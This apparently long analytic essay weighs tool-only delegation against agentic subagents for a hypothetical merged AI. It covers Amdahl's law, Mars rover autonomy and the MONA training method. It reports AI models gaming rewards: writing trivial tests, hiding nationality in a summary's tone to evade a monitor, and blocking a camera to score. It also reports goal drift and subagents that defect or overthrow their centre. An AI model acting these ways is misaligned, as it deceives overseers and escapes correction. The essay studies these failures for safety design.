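The 13.4 points are close to the 15 in the example, but they are not a reliable measure of the capability loss in the formula, because a success rate counts tasks and ignores what they are worth. If the tasks that a restricted system fails include the most valuable ones, such as noticing that an entire line of research is mistaken, the loss could be much larger than 13.4% of the value. The figures also leave out nearly everything on the other side of the formula. They count a repair that passes its tests as a success whatever the agent was trying to do, and they don't include the work of monitoring the agent.

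The quality of the surrounding software also makes comparisons harder. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five agents that all ran GPT-4o on the 300 Lite problems. The best agent fixed 147 problems, but at least one agent fixed 184 and all five fixed only 52. An agent can therefore lose to a pipeline just because the pipeline has better instructions. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also concludes that the effects of a model and the software around it cannot be cleanly separated. With Claude Opus 4.6, one program took 41% of its answers from the printed output of unmodified code, and another took only 21%. A merged AI would presumably design both better pipelines and better agents than people do.

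The most serious limitation is that these tests consist of bounded tasks. Somebody has already noticed the bug, described it and decided it is worth fixing, and a set of tests shows when the work is done. Tools should do well under those conditions. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) makes the general point that an open task tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a task with detailed guidance tests whether it can carry out and adapt one. Detailed guidance can raise performance while reducing autonomy, so a high score in a pipeline is weak evidence of how well a system would do if it had to find the method itself.

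The restriction could hold back stronger systems either more or less than weaker ones. The results from CaMeL suggest that stronger models lose less capability on a given set of tasks, because they can foresee more of what a plan will need. But stronger systems also take on longer projects. If each step of a plan has a 95% chance of going as expected, a ten-step plan needs no changes about 60% of the time, and a hundred-step plan only about 0.6%. When a plan does need changes, a subagent could make them on the spot, while a tool would have to stop and wait for the centre to make them.

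## How much speed the restriction costs

A tool that encounters a situation its instructions don't cover may have to wait for an answer, either because the centre is busy with other tools or because messages take time to travel. A more powerful centre could work through its queue faster, but the speed of light would still limit how quickly messages travel.

### A busy centre

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job when part of it has to happen in one place. Suppose a share s of the work needs the centre, and N tools can divide the rest equally between them. Compared with one worker doing everything at the same pace,

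speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

With 1,000 tools and a central share of 5%, the job goes about 20 times faster. A million tools would increase that speed by only about 2%, because the centre's own work already takes nearly all the time. With a central share of 0.5%, 1,000 tools make the job about 167 times faster.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the law to a human who oversees a trading program. If the human takes up half the time of each decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast, so its owners have a strong reason to remove the human. People think no faster when the software improves, so their share of the delay grows. The centre of a merged AI is also software and can speed up along with its tools, so the twofold limit does not carry over to it.

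The centre's speed relative to its tools still matters. If a tool works for 19 minutes on each task and the centre then spends 1 minute on the result, the centre accounts for 5% of the total time. If the centre thinks ten times faster, its share falls to about 0.5%, but if the tools also become ten times faster, it returns to 5%. The centre can consider several questions at once if they are unrelated. Requests for the same steel are harder because it has to compare them before it can answer any.

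Amdahl's law also leaves out queues. Requests arrive irregularly, so they sometimes pile up even when the centre could handle the average number. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer, the average time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ). Here μ is the number of requests the centre can answer per second, and λ is the number that arrive per second. A centre that can answer 100 requests a second takes 0.02 seconds on average if 50 arrive each second, but one second if 99 do. To answer quickly, it therefore needs a good deal of spare capacity, or fewer requests.

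### Referring only the exceptions

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published an influential model of how organisations save their experts' time. As *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) summarises it, people at lower levels solve routine problems and refer rarer, harder ones upward. Because knowledge is hard to acquire, workers learn to deal with the most common problems and a few specialists learn the rest.

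Suppose a furnace tool meets 1,000 problems a day. Half are of the most common type, a quarter are of the next most common, an eighth of the next, and so on. The centre spends one second on each problem it receives. Preparing the tool to handle one more type uses resources worth 10 seconds of the centre's time per day. The first type saves the centre 500 seconds a day and the sixth saves about 16, but the seventh would save only about 8. The tool should therefore learn six types and refer the remaining 16 or so problems to the centre each day. If the centre became busier and its time twice as valuable, the seventh type would be worth learning too.

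Letting the tools handle most problems themselves can greatly reduce the centre's share of the work. If the centre does 5% of the work when it handles every problem, referring only one problem in ten to it cuts its share to 0.5%, as long as the tools can handle the others equally quickly. With 1,000 tools, the speedup rises from about 20 times to about 167 times.

Under tool-only delegation, a tool learns to handle a type of problem by receiving an approved procedure for it, such as reheating any glass that comes out cloudy. The tool also has to detect when none of its procedures fits. If it misclassifies a new fault as a familiar one, it will apply the wrong procedure, and the centre may not find out about the fault until much later.

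The centre could add an advisory tool to answer some of the harder questions, but checking its answers takes time. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm where an AI advises workers on problems they would otherwise take to an expert, and humans must validate all the work it guides. The firm can then employ less knowledgeable workers, who need guidance on more of their tasks. As a result, each expert may suddenly be able to support fewer workers when the firm adopts the AI.

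A merged AI could run into the same difficulty. Suppose the centre handles 100 exceptions a day at 10 seconds each, or 1,000 seconds. If an advisory tool answers 90 of them, the centre spends 100 seconds on the other 10. Checking all 90 answers at 5 seconds each would bring the total to 550 seconds, while checking a random tenth of them would bring it to 145. Checking only a sample is reasonable when a wrong answer spoils one mirror, but much less so when it could black out a city.

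Receiving too much information can also slow the centre. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session in which one AI coordinated four others. Three of the jobs took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them at the same time took about 12 minutes instead of about 25. But when the coordinator checked on progress, it twice loaded the complete record of another agent's work, tens of thousands of tokens (fragments of words) long. Those records stayed in the coordinator's working memory and took up some of its attention at every later step. This was a single session, and Garg had no exact measure of the effect, but it still gives a centre good reason to ask its tools for short answers in a fixed format.

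Garg also considered making the coordinator ask for approval before starting any new agent. He dropped the idea because it would have delayed every session, and he expected to start approving requests without thinking. A merged AI may not get bored, but if it approves 9,999 requests out of 10,000, it should probably look for a rule that identifies the one it rejects.

### Measured overhead

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra work coordination creates in present-day AI. It compared agents working alone with several kinds of team, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with similar computing budgets. A lone agent took 7.2 turns on average, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A team with a central coordinator took 27.7 turns, or 285% more, and succeeded about as often (46.3% of the time, compared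 with 46.6% for a lone agent). When team members could also message each other, the team took 515% more turns than a lone agent.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, a coordinated team succeeded 63.1% of the time and a lone agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One member could study company filings while others looked at regulatory news and operations. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a lone agent. To make a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team of three assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third member's work was necessary.

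These figures are a poor guide to the delays in a merged AI. They count turns rather than minutes, and members of a team can work at the same time. The teams in the study were also made up of agents that choose their own steps, whereas the centre of a merged AI would call tools. In that respect the centre is more like the study's lone agents, which used tools such as web search. It might avoid much of the overhead of a team, but it could also miss the gains that teams made in financial analysis, where the lone agent followed one line of enquiry after another. To get those gains, the centre would have to think of several questions at the start and send them to different tools.

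Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns. The curve predicts a steep rise, from about 69 turns for a team of six to 157 for a team of ten, but it is based on averages from small teams of 2025 models. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that few studies of software development have examined team size, coordination overhead and performance together. Nobody has measured a system close to the size of a centre with a thousand tools.

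### Distance

Suppose a job requires k decisions in succession, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Each step takes a time w of local work, and a message to the centre and its reply take a time L. If the centre makes every decision, the job takes

k(w + L).

If a local system makes the decisions after a single exchange with the centre, the job takes

kw + L.

Suppose a task involves 100 decisions, each decision takes one minute of work, and a round trip takes 20 minutes, which is typical of Mars when it is fairly close to Earth. The task takes 2,100 minutes if every decision needs its own round trip, and 120 minutes if the whole task needs only one. Inside a data centre, the two arrangements take almost the same time.

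| Where the work happens | Round trip | If the centre makes all 100 decisions | If a local system makes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data centre as the centre | 0.001 seconds | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 104 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Mars | 20 minutes | 2,100 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun | 8.5 years | 850 years | 8.5 years |

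For a long series of decisions, the ratio between the totals approaches 1 + L/w, so the slowdown depends on how long the round trip is relative to the work between decisions. Under central control, a Martian furnace that needs a new decision every minute takes up to 21 times as long, but one that cools glass for a day between decisions takes only about 1% longer.

Equipment also doesn't have to sit idle during the wait. If the site on Mars has 21 unrelated jobs, it can spend one minute on each in turn, and the answer about the first job will arrive just as it finishes with the last. Each job still takes 2,100 minutes, but the site does as much work per day as it would with local decisions. Delay matters most when a result is urgent or there is only one job.

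### Plans sent in advance

The centre can avoid many of these delays by sending a conditional plan, which specifies what to do in each of several situations. For example, the centre might tell the furnace tool to lower the temperature if the glass cracks and to continue otherwise. The tool can then respond without waiting for another message, and it still has no goal of its own.

Such plans can grow quickly, because k yes-or-no events that could affect a job have 2^k possible combinations of outcomes. Ten events give 1,024 branches, 20 give more than a million, and 100 give about 10^30, far too many for the centre to work out or for the tool to store.

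Often the centre doesn't need a rule for every combination of events. If replacing a clogged filter is right whatever else has happened, it needs only one rule, and 100 events of that kind need only 100 rules. The number becomes huge when the right response depends on the combination, as when a cracked mirror is worth recasting only if there is enough power and spare glass. But the centre can still ignore unlikely combinations. Suppose there are 100 possible failures, each with an independent 1% chance of happening. A plan that covers every case with at most two failures has 5,051 branches and will be enough about 92% of the time, and in the other 8% the tool would have to ask the centre what to do.

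A feedback controller, which the rule also allows, needs no branches because one formula gives a response to every sensor reading. But it can correct only the quantity it measures.

Neither method helps with events the centre failed to foresee, because no plan, however large, has a branch for them. *Relic* (2026) discusses whether an AI organisation that needs a human decision should wait for it, slow down, carry on, or put off only the actions it cannot reverse. A centre could include the same choices in its instructions to tools. For example, a furnace tool that finds an unknown substance in the glass could keep the furnace hot, which wastes energy but leaves every option open until an answer arrives. Waiting for an answer would not work for a lorry whose brakes have failed.

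The remaining option is to plan on the spot. A local planner calculates a response to the situation that has occurred, so it doesn't need the other 10^30 branches. Unexpected situations therefore favour local planning, but the more a planner may decide, the closer it comes to being a subagent. The centre can still fix the planner's list of permitted actions, as it would for a lorry that may only steer, accelerate and brake. Engineers have had to make very similar choices for vehicles on Mars.

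### Driving on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) cannot steer a Mars rover directly, because each correction would arrive too late. For most of rover history, human planners studied images of the ground and sent the rover a route to follow. The Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012, covered only about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

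Perseverance, which landed in 2021, decides far more for itself. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, report that it had covered more than 42 kilometres by December 2025 and done over 90% of its driving autonomously. Their more detailed figures show that it chose its own path for a smaller share of the distance. It covered 75.3% in a mode that steers around hazards and 23.4% by directly following a path from Earth. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, explain that the 90% includes distance the self-driving system either "executed or evaluated", so it seems to count stretches where the software assessed the ground without choosing the route.

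Local planning evidently lets the rover drive further in a day. Its longest daily distance was 403 metres in the hazard-avoiding mode, compared with 93 metres when it directly followed a path sent from Earth. Perseverance also overtook Curiosity's total distance in about a third of the time. Maimone and colleagues attribute this partly to faster onboard computing, which makes the autonomous driving possible, and partly to a mission plan that allows long drives between places of scientific interest. The comparison between the two rovers therefore overstates the effect of autonomy.

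This local planning mostly fits the tool-only rule. People on Earth choose the destination and mark areas the rover must avoid. A route map from NASA also shows "keep-in zones", the only areas where the self-driving software may choose a path. The software has a fixed set of movements and does not choose where the mission goes next, so it can save days of waiting without an open-ended goal.

The rover was much slower when it met a situation its rules did not cover. In late 2024 it reached ground so featureless that its cameras could not track its movement, and two drives ended early. For the third drive, planners switched off the usual protection and required a successful position check only once every 20 metres. They knew the rover was designed to be able to free itself after driving that far without making progress. Crossing 75 metres of this ground took three drives over about nine days.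 A more independent rover might have found the same solution in minutes, but it would have had to decide to switch off a safety check itself.

Another improvement let the rover find its own position without help from Earth. Small errors in its position estimate add up as it drives, and on long drives they can reach 35 metres. The rover might then stop because its estimate placed it near dangerous ground. Its operators would compare its photographs with maps made from orbit, then tell it that it was safe to continue. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), this exchange could take a day or more, far longer than the signal takes to travel. The rover first located itself in regular operations in February 2026. The calculation takes about two minutes and finds the position to within about 25 centimetres.

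Finding a position is a good example of a bounded task. The program calculates one position and stops, and it affects where the rover goes next only through that result. The rover can check the result without contacting Earth. It runs the program at least twice, because the processor's memory is unreliable, and accepts a position only if the results agree closely enough. Before this change, the longest distance Perseverance had driven without human review was about 700 metres, over three Martian days.

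Anthropic's Claude models used images and slope data to choose the waypoints for the rover's first AI-planned drives, which covered 210 and 246 metres on 8 and 10 December 2025 (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. The AI did this planning on Earth, so it could reduce the work at the busy centre but not the number of exchanges with Mars. It also left L in the formulas unchanged.

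### Decisions that can wait

Drexler's general test for what to delegate is whether a decision is tactical or strategic. In tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading on a financial market, a slow choice can be worse than an imperfect one, so people will have good reason to let AI systems act directly. Strategic decisions guide actions over a long period, and their quality matters more than their speed, so people can keep these decisions for themselves. If they have to hurry, they can pick by instinct from a list of suggested options.

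Drexler admits that a very surprising event could require a completely new strategy faster than any human could choose one. He expects such events to be rare, especially for decision makers with very good advice. This is plausible, but even one such event might do more harm than years of ordinary delays.

In an emergency close to its centre, a merged AI would do better than Drexler's human decision makers. It could perhaps reconsider its whole strategy in the time it takes a person to read the list. The centre could therefore make many of the decisions that people delegate as tactical because they are too slow to make them.

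The farther away a site is, the more decisions have to be made there. However important a decision is, it has to be made locally if it is due before a signal can travel to the centre and back. On Mars that covers how to respond to a fire in a factory, but probably not what the factory should make next year. At Proxima Centauri it covers almost everything that Drexler would call strategic, including next year's production, since a question sent today would be answered in eight and a half years. Sending a copy of the centre would remove the delay, but the copy would be a second agent whose goals might change as it learned.

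The loss from delay can be added to the earlier comparison between tools and subagents. If D is the speed cost, measured as the value lost through the extra time, tools are better when

K + C + D < M + B + R.

In the earlier example, the centre ended up with 82 units of value using tools and 78 using ordinary subagents, so tools remain better as long as the loss from delay is less than 4. The series of 100 decisions on Mars takes 33 hours longer if the centre makes them all. If the project loses 1 unit of value per day, the total loss is about 1.4 and the centre should still use tools. If it loses 5 per day, the total is almost 7 and subagents are better. In a data centre, the same project would lose almost nothing to delay. At Proxima Centauri it would take more than 840 years longer, so tools could compete there only if the centre had foreseen nearly every decision before sending them out.

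## Arrangements between pure tools and free agents

If a centre finds tools too slow or too limited for a job, it can let an agent choose its own means but limit how long the agent lasts, how far ahead its training rewards it for planning, what it can reach, or which part of a plan it handles. These arrangements all relax the tool-only rule and bring back some agency costs in return for capability or speed.

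### Agents that last for one task

An agent can exist for a single job. The centre might tell it to repair a jammed drill and let it decide how. When the repair ends, the agent shuts down and keeps no memory of it. *Role Architectures*, an essay on using language models for important work, recommends episodic tasks of this kind, with designated inputs and actions for each role. Its reason is that good behaviour is much easier to achieve in one role than in every possible situation.

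Such an agent can deal with surprises on the spot, so it avoids most of the delay that a tool would cause and recovers some capability. But the centre again has to worry about hidden action. For example, the agent might take parts from a working drill to finish sooner, so something has to inspect the result. Its short life at least gives it little time to hoard supplies or drift from its instructions.

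Drift is a real problem in language models. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which four models managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as low carbon emissions, then saw news and emails that favoured profit. In another test, the models had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. All four drifted to some extent, and they drifted further after spending longer on the temporary goal.

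Newer models drift less on their own but can inherit drift from other models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps of similar pressure in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In one version, the models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

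Wiping an agent's memory therefore does little good if its replacement reads the old agent's full record. A safer handover would give the replacement a fresh brief from the centre and a short list of facts about the site. But each agent would then have to relearn things, which takes time. If learning the layout of a mine takes 2 hours and a repair takes 4, ten separate agents need 60 hours of work for ten repairs, while one lasting agent needs 42.

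### Short horizons and long-term approval

The centre can also limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn a long sequence of steps that earns a high score in a way nobody wanted or understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a different method, whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training favours the action with the highest value of

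reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still learn to do things that don't help until much later, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

Suppose an agent at a mine places sensors and then digs, and its score for digging depends on the sensor readings. Sensible placement leads to a score of 6, but placing the sensors beside an unusually rich rock leads to a score of 10 for the same digging, so ordinary training favours the trick. Under MONA, the centre rates the placements before any digging. If it gives the sensible placement 5 and the odd one 1, training favours the sensible placement, even if the centre never realises that the other was a trick.

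Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

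In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

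The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original project's published data. Ordinary training produced the cheat 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

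The MONA agents gave up reward in all three environments, but most of it was for behaviour nobody wanted. Losing good ideas that the overseer cannot recognise is more worrying. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. A merged AI's centre might lose less, because it could probably follow its agents' reasoning better than people can. It would still undervalue ideas that depend on local knowledge it lacks, and lacking that knowledge is often why it delegated the job.

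MONA regains much of the lost speed, because the centre can do its slow judging during training and the agent can then act without asking. But it again allows losses from cheating within a single step. The programming agent, for instance, could write the expected answers into its code. The agent also has a reason to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps small enough that each can be evaluated accurately and none can do unacceptable harm.

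The overseer has to base its approval on a prediction of what will help, because approval based on results rewards whatever produces them, including cheating. In one variant of the loan test, a frozen model made the decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on how good that decision was. The agent soon went back to hiding nationality in the tone.

A busy centre might train a cheaper system to give the approval. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The pilot was small, with at most about 3,000 training steps compared with roughly a million in the original work. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the classifiers worked.

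### Limits on skill, resources and access

Another approach is to use many agents that each lack something they would need to do serious harm. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for restricting each agent's abilities, resources and access, and for combining such agents into a capable system.

A limit works only if it restricts something the agent relies on. Hyland and colleagues compare a chess program that looks up positions in a stored table with one that calculates ahead. Extra computing time during a game helps only the program that calculates, while extra memory for past games helps only the one with the table. A cap on computing time would therefore not restrain an agent that already has a stored answer.

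Limits on access can prevent dangerous combinations of abilities. Strangers can easily get an agent to leak private data if it can read that data, receive their messages and send messages out, even if each ability is harmless alone. A mine, for example, could use one agent to read its geological surveys and another to talk to outside suppliers.

This arrangement recovers capability, because each agent can use its own judgement within its limits, and it reduces how much any one agent can destroy. But the centre must again monitor the agents, including how they interact. Hyland and colleagues accept that the whole system will have less general capability for the same computing power. They argue that this is well worth it, but offer no measurements. They also concede that open-ended research may not divide neatly and that useful skills may be inseparable from dangerous ones. For example, an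 agent that is good at planning a way round a rockfall can probably also get past a lock.

Hyland and colleagues, like Ngo, worry that whatever coordinates the parts could become too powerful. This is another reason for the centre to coordinate them.

### Separating proposals, judgement and action

Drexler's open agency model, published in 2023, divides agency among systems with different roles. Several generative models propose plans, independent critics compare them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets. Monitoring then guides revisions. The open agency model limits each system's role but not its competence, so a very capable AI could fill any of the roles.

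Proposing and judging work much as they do in the telescope project, but the systems carrying out the plan can be agents with some freedom over how to complete each step. A proposer cannot count on carrying out its own plan, so it has less opportunity to include later steps that only it understands. The plan also has to make sense to whatever system carries it out, and Drexler suggests treating a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

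The centre gets ambitious planning without giving the planner control of any machinery. But the agents that carry out each step can still take some hidden action, and the centre has to obtain several proposals when it will use only one. The centre gains little speed if it chooses every plan itself. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for narrow work with fast decisions, such as driving, and recommends separating planning from execution for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

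### Transferring authority by degrees

The centre can also vary an agent's freedom over time. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers first justify using an agent instead of something simpler, and then define its autonomy in a graduated policy. Tomašev and colleagues describe in more detail how this could work, but their framework is a design proposal without experiments.

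Tomašev and colleagues would allow delegation only where somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If a job is too subjective or expensive to check, the delegator divides it into smaller jobs until each one has a suitable test. For example, a delegator could not assign "make the mine safer" but could assign "replace these forty roof bolts and test each at 10 tonnes".

Authority can grow with an agent's record. A new agent might have a spending cap and required checks, while a trusted one might work with few interruptions. The record has to account for how difficult the jobs were, because an agent can build a spotless history by accepting only easy ones. For dangerous work, permission lasts only as long as the job. An agent that delegates part of its work can pass on only the permissions that part needs, and a suspicious action cancels permissions all the way down the chain of delegation.

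Accountability is the hardest part to transfer to a merged AI. Tomašev and colleagues propose points in a chain of delegation where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask for new authority. Liability means little for a part that owns nothing, so inside a merged AI the useful option is to stop and ask. But a part at a distant site that stops to ask must again wait for a reply.

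These procedures use resources. If writing and checking a specification takes 2 units of resources and the job is worth 1.5, the centre should skip them. Tomašev and colleagues would skip them for short, predictable jobs with little at stake.

### A formula for autonomy

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, tries to calculate how much to delegate. The method minimises the total cost of oversight while still meeting a quality target. If σ is the share of a type of task that an agent gets right before anyone corrects it, the agent should receive supervised work of that type in proportion to

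σ√(σ(1 − σ)),

up to a ceiling that depends on trust. The formula gives 0.25 for an agent that is right half the time, 0.32 at 75%, which is the peak, and only 0.10 at 99%.

The formula is an odd rule for granting freedom, because it gives a nearly perfect agent less than a third as much work as a mediocre one. This happens because Azevedo's measure of cost rises steeply as σ approaches 1. The formula makes more sense as a guide to where review is worthwhile, since checking a nearly perfect agent rarely finds an error.

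Azevedo's distinction between an agent's own success rate and the rate after correction is more useful. Suppose an agent gets two-thirds of its decisions right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so that 90% of the finished work is right. A centre that looked only at the finished work would overrate the agent by 35% and might extend its permissions too soon.

Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before it needs attention:

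time = (best achievable quality − required quality − loss from complexity) / rate of decline.

In the simulations, quality fell by about 0.02 for each bit of freedom, where a free choice between two equally likely options is one bit. Suppose a digging agent can reach a quality of 0.90, needs at least 0.80, and loses 0.01 a month as conditions change. With four options at one decision point (2 bits), it starts at 0.86 and can run for 6 months before falling below 0.80. With sixteen options (4 bits), it starts at 0.82 and can run for only 2 months.

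Azevedo tested these formulas mainly in simulations that make the same assumptions and in which agents do not adapt to the reviewer. A subagent with its own aims could save its worst conduct for work that nobody checks. The formulas are therefore better suited to honest mistakes than to subagents with diverging goals.

### The case against close management

Limits may weaken an agent more than the centre intends, because blocking a few harmful actions usually means blocking many useful ones that resemble them. The effect also builds up over a long plan. If a rule randomly blocks 2% of the steps an agent might need, a 50-step plan has only a 36% chance of avoiding every block. An agent that often fails for reasons it can't predict is also a poor foundation for more complicated work.

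The harm would be smaller than in this example if the agent knew its limits beforehand, because it could plan around them. Limits on access also tend to do less harm than limits on what an agent may think about. A repair agent locked out of the power station can still consider any repair to a drill, whereas one forbidden to reason about electricity couldn't fix the drill's motor.

The alternative is to choose agents for their values, such as honesty and willingness to accept correction, and then leave them largely alone. That would recover nearly all the lost capability. But the centre would have to tell which agents really had those values, so hidden information is a problem here too. Close management is most useful when the centre cannot tell, and becomes more wasteful as its judgement improves.

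### A mine on Mars

Suppose a merged AI wants iron from a mine on Mars, where getting an answer from the centre takes 20 minutes. The centre could divide the work like this.

| Job | Who does it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep air pressure and conveyor speed steady | Tools | An approved formula and a safe range |
| Drill test holes | Tools | A list of places and depths |
| Repair a drill or clear a rockfall | One-task agents | One tunnel, 12 hours, listed spare parts, no memory |
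| Choose where to dig each day | An agent with a one-day horizon | Training on the centre's approval; no new tunnels |
| Plan a new tunnel | Separate proposers and critics | Reports only |
| Set output, approve tunnels, extend permissions, retrain agents | The centre | None within the merged AI |

Agents handle repairs because repairs are urgent and hard to specify in advance. Suppose the mine has 1,000 faults a month and the tools' approved procedures fix 900. Each of the other 100 needs 30 decisions in a row, so a repair run by the centre would spend 10 hours waiting for messages, for a total of 1,000 hours across the 100 repairs. One-task agents could take 90 of these repairs and leave the 10 most dangerous to the centre, which would avoid 900 hours of delay. Suppose also that, for each repair an agent does, checking its work is as bad as 1 hour of delay and its misconduct is on average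 as bad as another 3. The agents would then add losses equal to 360 hours of delay, and the mine would still gain the equivalent of 540 hours.

The limits matter most for rare disasters. Suppose one repair in 10,000 goes as badly as the agent's access allows. An agent confined to one tunnel might destroy 1,000 units of value, an expected loss of 0.1 per repair. An agent with control of the whole mine might destroy a million units, an expected loss of 100 per repair, which is far more than the 10 that the centre saves by delegating the repair.

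Repair agents built from one model could share a flaw, as critics can, and fail in every tunnel at once. Running only a few at a time would limit the damage.

The mine should also need fewer agents as it gets older. Hyland and colleagues suggest letting a flexible system find a solution once and then storing that solution as a narrow, reusable skill with a known failure rate. If ten repair agents clear the same kind of jam in the same way, the centre can test that method, approve it as a procedure and give the next such jam to a tool.

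## Whether competition would end the restriction

A merged AI with no rivals doesn't need to be fast. One that shares the world with other AIs may have to keep up with them, because a rival that grows much larger can outbid it for resources or defeat it in a war. If the rivals use subagents, the pressure on the merged AI to use them too depends heavily on how loyal those subagents are.

### What the rule costs with and without rivals

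Suppose, for illustration, that a merged AI grows at 90% a year when it uses only tools. With subagents it would grow at 95% after agency costs, but their goals diverge from its own, so there is a 6% yearly risk that they defect and ruin it. Dai hoped that copies of a single AGI would be faithful subagents. Faithful subagents would remove that risk and much of the monitoring, which might raise growth to 100%. These rates compound continuously, so after t years an AI that grows at rate g is e^(gt) times its original size, and an AI that faces a yearly risk h has an e^(−ht) chance of having avoided ruin.

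| | Tools only | Subagents that diverge | Faithful subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Yearly risk of ruin | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| Survivors after ten years, out of 20 | 20 | about 11 | 20 |
| Size of each survivor, compared with a tool user | 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| Average size, counting the ruined as zero | 1 | 0.90 | 2.72 |

Unless it is very impatient, a merged AI with no rivals would keep the rule, which only slows its growth. It would need about ten years and seven months to reach the size it could have reached in ten years with diverging subagents, but it would avoid a 45% chance of ruin on the way.

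If its rivals have faithful subagents, the rule is hard to defend. Against one such rival that starts at the same size, the tool user's share of their combined resources falls from 50% to 27% in ten years and to 12% in twenty. The merged AI would do better to make faithful subagents too, but it may not know how, and it may struggle to tell whether the rival knows how or has just been lucky. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival's subagents are faithful, and otherwise expects the 6% yearly risk. If the rival survives ten years, that alone should raise the estimate only to 65%, because a rival with disloyal subagents would survive that long more than half the time.

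### How a bad bet can win

After ten years, the tool user's expected size is about 10% larger than that of rivals whose subagents diverge, because their 6% risk of ruin outweighs their 5 extra points of growth. The two expected sizes would be equal at a risk of 5%, and at 3% the subagents would be worth having.

But the AIs that end up in charge may be the ones using the strategy that does worse on average. Suppose 20 AIs use tools and 20 use subagents. After ten years, about nine of the subagent users have failed, and the other 11 are the largest AIs. Anyone who copies the most successful AIs will then copy the worse strategy, because the failures are no longer there to learn from.

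The number of rivals matters too. Suppose that in the tenth year the largest AI takes everything. A tool user with one agent-using rival wins if that rival has come to ruin, which happens 45% of the time. With 20 such rivals, it wins only if all of them have come to ruin, which has a chance of about one in eight million if they fail independently. Using subagents is a bad bet for each rival, but at least one of the 20 will almost certainly avoid ruin. If they all built their subagents by the same method, however, a shared flaw might ruin all 20 at once, and the tool user's chance could be as high as 45%.

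The tool user's position improves if it can survive long enough. After 50 years only about one of the 20 rivals would remain, though it would be 12 times the tool user's size, and after 100 years there would probably be none. A merged AI that larger rivals cannot conquer therefore has good reason to wait. However, a rival's ruin may not remove the competition, because subagents that overthrow their centre might keep its factories and go on growing, with goals that nobody chose.

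Shulman described the same kind of pressure among software emulations of human brains. If a change to the software raised productivity but also the risk of insanity or altered values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it.

The 6% figure is the most open to doubt. Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that agency losses generally grow roughly in proportion to activity, so a principal that gets twice as much done loses about twice as much. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, yet still find only modest losses. Hanson's example is a twelve-year-old monarch who needs somebody to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing a more capable manager.

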